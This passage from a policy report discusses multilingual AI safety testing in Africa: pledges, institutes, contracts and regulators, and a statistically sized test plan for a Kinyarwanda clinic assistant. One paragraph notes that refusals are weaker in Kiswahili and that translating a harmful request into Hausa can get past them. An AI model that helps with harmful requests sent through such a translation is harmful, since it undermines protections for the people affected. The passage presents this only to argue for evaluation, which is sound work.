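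The exact wording matters for Kinyarwanda. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports that the subset of languages to be tested will come from under-represented ones. The Indian Express and Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) mention only a subset of languages, so under their version a company could keep its promise by testing in Hindi, Spanish and French. The only reported deadline is for statistics on how people use AI, which the companies will publish by the next summit, in Switzerland.

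It is hard to tell whether the pledge has changed anything. Anthropic's September system card averages scores over 42 languages, which would probably satisfy the pledge even though the safety tests cover only seven. But Anthropic might have done the same without the pledge. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gave less detail on languages. Either company may have done work that it hasn't published. Rwanda needs tests much like Samiksha, which Microsoft, another signatory, built with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project and India's community health workers. The health workers explained which words people use and how long they like answers to be.

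That example comes from Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They welcome the pledge but don't want companies to be the only testers, because companies pick which outsiders get special access and can choose which findings they act on. They ask for independent tests and for companies to publish their own test results. They also doubt that a general test carries over to a particular use. For example, health questions translated from English may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is common in India, and a developer in California may not notice the gap.

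Companies could reply that nobody can test everywhere. A model will answer in Ewe whenever someone types in Ewe, whether or not the company sells anything in Togo, and a strict testing rule might push companies to block small languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin et al., 2025) makes the more modest request that companies report which languages their work covers, which avoids this problem. A ministry that didn't find Kinyarwanda on the list would know that it had to arrange its own test.

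### National institutes

A government body can run this kind of testing, as Singapore's did in a 2025 exercise. Testers tried to break AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages across nine countries, using a list of cultural biases written for the region. Adams and colleagues report that the testers succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English.

*Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) recommends that each African country develop a national mechanism to oversee AI. Few governments are close to having one that could test a model. In a foreword to the global index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, counts only 28 of 135 countries with an independent oversight body. The index's first edition, with data up to November 2023, found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 11 of 41 African countries. Kenya, which has gone furthest, takes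 part in joint government testing but has no dedicated institute.

Money could fix that in time. A harder problem is that the state itself may misuse AI. Tombe and Kilungu describe Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024, when activists built a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause. Meanwhile, networks of new accounts spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures, some showing protesters with Russian flags. Tombe and Kilungu count this campaign as manipulation by the state. An institute that depends on such a government for funding would have good reason not to test how readily a model writes pro-government propaganda. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence in 35 countries that governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights.

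The objection is much weaker for malaria doses, because no government gains from a wrong one. A health ministry could therefore pay for clinical tests, while universities and civil society groups test political manipulation with money from elsewhere. Azime and colleagues also want research institutions to lead work on test sets for African languages.

### Groups of countries

Most African countries are too small to need their own full institute. The OECD recommends sharing benchmarks, pooling computing power through the African Union or regional blocs, and having every government name a contact person for this work.

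AI4D's more ambitious safety agenda of August 2025, by Samuel Segun and 24 co-authors, calls for an African AI Safety Institute, benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of ten years or more. The forum would track incidents, draft model rules and negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. Negotiating may be the most valuable of these tasks, because a company can ignore a request for a safety test from Togo alone far more easily than a joint request.

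As written, though, the plan would do little for a nurse who uses a foreign chatbot. The institute would test locally developed models, and the language benchmarks are mainly for a system that detects deepfakes and disinformation. AI4D also proposes that the institute evaluate frontier models, but says this needs advanced computing power, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Large automated evaluations and running the biggest open-weight models do need that power. Sending a commercial model 2,000 questions takes only an internet connection and a modest budget, so the institute could start there and spend most of its money on graders.

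Regional politics could also slow joint testing. Hausa speakers live mainly in Nigeria and Niger, and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in 2025. AI4D warns that companies could create a new hierarchy among African languages by favouring a few commercially attractive ones, and a shared institute that covers 25 of more than 2,000 languages would face the same complaint. Smaller groups of countries would be easier to organise. Kenya already has people who have graded Swahili answers, and it could run a Swahili test with Tanzania and Uganda, much as Singapore ran its exercise, without waiting for the African Union.

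### Contracts

A government that is about to sign a deal can act sooner than any of these bodies. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, writes in the global index that governments usually adopt AI through many small decisions about purchases, suppliers and office software that formal AI rules often don't cover. Adams and colleagues therefore put transparent procurement among their first priorities, along with public registers of the systems that governments use and ways for people to challenge them. Only 18% of the countries they assessed require governments to disclose such systems.

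For a clinic tool, the main terms might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Testing | A university that the ministry chooses tests the tool in the national language before launch and publishes the results |
| Model changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old version running until the ministry has retested |
| Reporting | The supplier and the clinics report serious errors to the ministry within 72 hours |
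| Exit | The ministry keeps its test questions, grades and records, and the supplier helps it to move to another model |

The 72 hours match what the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed in July 2026 for AI incidents, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). The published terms of Rwanda's agreements contain almost nothing like this table.

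A government that gets a model for free may feel that it can't ask for much. Dhar argues more broadly that countries in the Global South have to regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace. But companies also gain from these deals, since a national health programme is good advertising. Donors also have influence. The Gates Foundation could make a Kinyarwanda test a condition of its share of Horizon1000, and OpenAI would be unlikely to abandon the programme over it.

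Contracts can't reach the nurse who opens a free chatbot on her own phone.

### Existing regulators

Regulators in many African countries could oversee AI deployment, at least in principle. AI4D counts 36 African countries with data-protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Zambia's strategy extends its telecoms regulator's powers to cover AI rules and ethics. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, thinks African countries may be turning to AI strategies too early, and that existing legal instruments could deal with data, liability and risk.

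Its researchers also raise the main doubt about this approach, which is enforcement. They want stricter rules for AI in health and education, but ask how governments that have failed to secure compliance with data-protection law would enforce them. Regulators may also decide that a tool isn't their responsibility, as Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board did with AI Consult.

However, a regulator doesn't have to run the tests. Medicines regulators mostly judge trials that manufacturers have paid for. A regulator can decide how much risk is acceptable, and the OECD wants regulators to state that decision openly so that excessive caution doesn't block useful tools. A university that finds 87% of a tool's answers acceptable has no authority to decide whether that is enough.

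These proposals can be combined. For a clinic tool, the contract could require the supplier to cooperate, a university could run the tests, the regulator could set the pass mark, and a neighbouring country could reuse the questions. Contracts are the best place to start because they need no new law or institution.

### Which harms come first

AI4D sorts risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society, as the International AI Safety Report 2025 does, but its examples are African. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. In 2020, Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time. Meta's moderation also failed to flag hate speech in Ethiopia during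 the Tigray war. AI4D also counts lost call-centre jobs, water use and electronic waste as risks. No test of a model can detect these, so AI4D's idea of safety is much wider than model evaluation.

Peppin and colleagues address the narrower problem that models are less capable and less safe outside a handful of dominant languages, which exposes people who speak other languages to more harm even when nobody intends it. They propose better multilingual data, openness about language coverage, and research. They also discuss the weaknesses of machine-translated tests and LLM judges, which have caused problems in nearly every African safety test so far.

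The frontier laboratories and government institutes developed around a different set of dangers. The focus of the global AI summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to real-world effects in New Delhi in 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Concern about catastrophe remains, and the Strategic Foresight Group called for common standards and pre-deployment tests to guard against extreme cyber, biological and autonomous threats. Most African governments put neither set of harms first. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read their speeches, press releases and strategies and found much interest in AI's opportunities and comparatively little in safety.

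The two lists also overlap. AI4D raises concerns about autonomous drones and about armed groups such as Boko Haram using open-source AI for propaganda, and it calls for the African institute to study large-scale risks.

African institutes could reasonably leave testing for the most severe risks to others. Pathogens cross borders, and a model's knowledge of biology is the same wherever its users live, so one thorough test before release can serve everyone. An African institute that repeated the test would spend scarce money to learn very little, and would probably not get the necessary access to unreleased models.

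This argument is convincing for a model's capabilities, but less so for its safeguards. In the Network's agent exercise, both models refused harmful requests less often in Kiswahili than in English. Someone in London could use free software to translate a dangerous request into Hausa and the answer into English. Testing refusals in Hausa would protect people in London too, so the laboratories and richer governments have their own reasons to pay for it.

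Defences also vary, and AI4D notes that many government websites in Africa have weak security. A model that can't break into a German bank might still break into a small country's tax office, and testers who use only well-defended targets would probably rate it as harmless. African testers could add much more by testing models against weakly defended systems than by repeating the biology tests.

### The cost of waiting

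Requiring full testing before deployment also harms patients. If the alternative to an AI tool is no clinician at all, as it was for tuberculosis screening in the refugee camps in Chad, some patients will die before testing is finished, and nobody files incident reports about those deaths.

A rough calculation helps to show when testing first is worth it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a tool does more harm than good, and that a bad tool does as much harm in a month as a good one does good. A one-month test that catches every bad tool then costs 0.95 months of benefit on average, because 95% of the time it delays something useful. Launching without a test costs 5% of however long the harm goes unnoticed:

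| Choice | Average cost, in months of benefit |
|---|---|
| Test for a month, then launch | 0.95 |
| Launch at once, notice harm after two years | 1.2 |
| Launch at once, notice harm after three months | 0.15 |
| Test for a year, then launch | 11.4 |

The figures are invented, and a scandal could do more harm than they include by destroying trust in later tools. But the pattern holds for a fairly wide range of numbers. A test that takes a few weeks is worth the delay if nobody will monitor the tool afterwards. A year-long trial before any use usually isn't worth the delay. Good monitoring makes an early launch much safer. Waiting a month does less harm in a Rwandan clinic, which has staff, than in a camp that has none.

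### A test plan for a clinic assistant in Kinyarwanda

Suppose Rwanda's health ministry wants to give community health workers an assistant that runs on a frontier model. A worker describes a patient by voice and gets advice in Kinyarwanda. If the patient then goes to a clinic, the assistant writes a summary for the nurse.

| Test | Prompts | What counts as a failure | Graders per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
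| Everyday questions about fever, pregnancy and sick children | 680 in each of three versions | Wrong or incomplete advice, a wrong dose, an answer the worker couldn't follow | Two doctors or senior nurses |
| Danger signs, such as convulsions or bleeding in pregnancy | 300 in Kinyarwanda | No urgent referral | Two doctors or senior nurses |
| Summaries for the nurse | 200 recorded consultations | A missing pregnancy, allergy or current medicine | Two doctors or senior nurses |
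| Misuse and over-refusal | 200 harmful requests in Kinyarwanda and 200 harmless ones that look similar | Help with a harmful request, refusal of a harmless one, a garbled answer | Three native speakers |

The three versions are Kinyarwanda, English for comparison, and Kinyarwanda mixed with English and French words. The mixed version matters because people in multilingual countries often combine languages in one sentence, while developers design safety filters in English and check them on benchmarks in high-resource languages, as *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out. The questions should come from health workers, not from an English benchmark. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre already has thousands of unpublished ones. Some questions should be voice recordings from villages, with uncorrected transcripts.

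The number 680 comes from the smallest gap that the ministry wants to detect. Suppose 90% of the answers are acceptable in English and 85% in Kinyarwanda. With n different prompts in each language, the measured gap will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. At 95% confidence, testers report a gap only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, so they will find a gap that doesn't exist about one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), they need it to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

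n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which here is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per language. Smaller gaps need far more:

| Acceptable in English | Acceptable in Kinyarwanda | Prompts per language |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 90% | 88% | about 3,830 |
| 99% | 98% | about 2,310 |

If answers had been scored pass or fail, the Rwandan study's 401 English and 105 Kinyarwanda questions would have been enough to reliably detect a drop from 90% to about 78%, but not a smaller one.

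The formula assumes different questions in each language, but asking the same ones in both takes fewer questions. If only 10% of the questions got a different verdict in the two languages, about 310 would be enough. Nobody knows that percentage in advance, so 680 is the safer choice. A test of that size would still miss a true five-point gap one time in five, so finding no gap wouldn't prove that there is none.

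Average scores also can't rule out rare but serious failures, so danger signs have their own test. If the assistant refers all 300 urgent cases, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. To detect rarer failures, the ministry would need to keep checking samples of real conversations after launch.

Two doctors or nurses would grade each of 2,540 answers without knowing which model wrote it, and a third would decide when they disagreed. At the $9.17 per question that senior doctors earned in the Rwandan study, this would cost about $47,000 before the third opinions, slightly less than Horizon1000's maximum for a single clinic. At five minutes per grade, it would take about 420 hours, or roughly a week for each of ten graders. That time would come out of patient care in a country that is short of doctors. An LLM judge could take over some of the routine grading if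 tests on human-graded answers first showed that it catches nearly all the failures.

The ministry or its regulator should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, for example at least 85% acceptable answers in Kinyarwanda and no missed danger signs. Kenyan officers' notes contained treatment errors in about half of visits, so 85% is not as low as it sounds. The fairest comparison is with current care, so some nurses should answer a sample of the same questions, with their answers mixed in among the model's.

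The model will change after the first round of testing. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1, and repeating the whole plan that often would overwork the graders. A shorter retest could put the 300 danger signs and 310 everyday questions in Kinyarwanda to both the old and new models. Only the new answers need grading, which would take about 100 hours. The ministry could also skip some versions if its contract lets it keep the old model for a while. It should also retest after getting new malaria guidelines, speech-recognition software or instructions from the supplier, because any of these can change the advice even if the model stays the same.

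Each test also sends the questions to the supplier. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on them, and the ministry should replace some every year with new questions from health workers.
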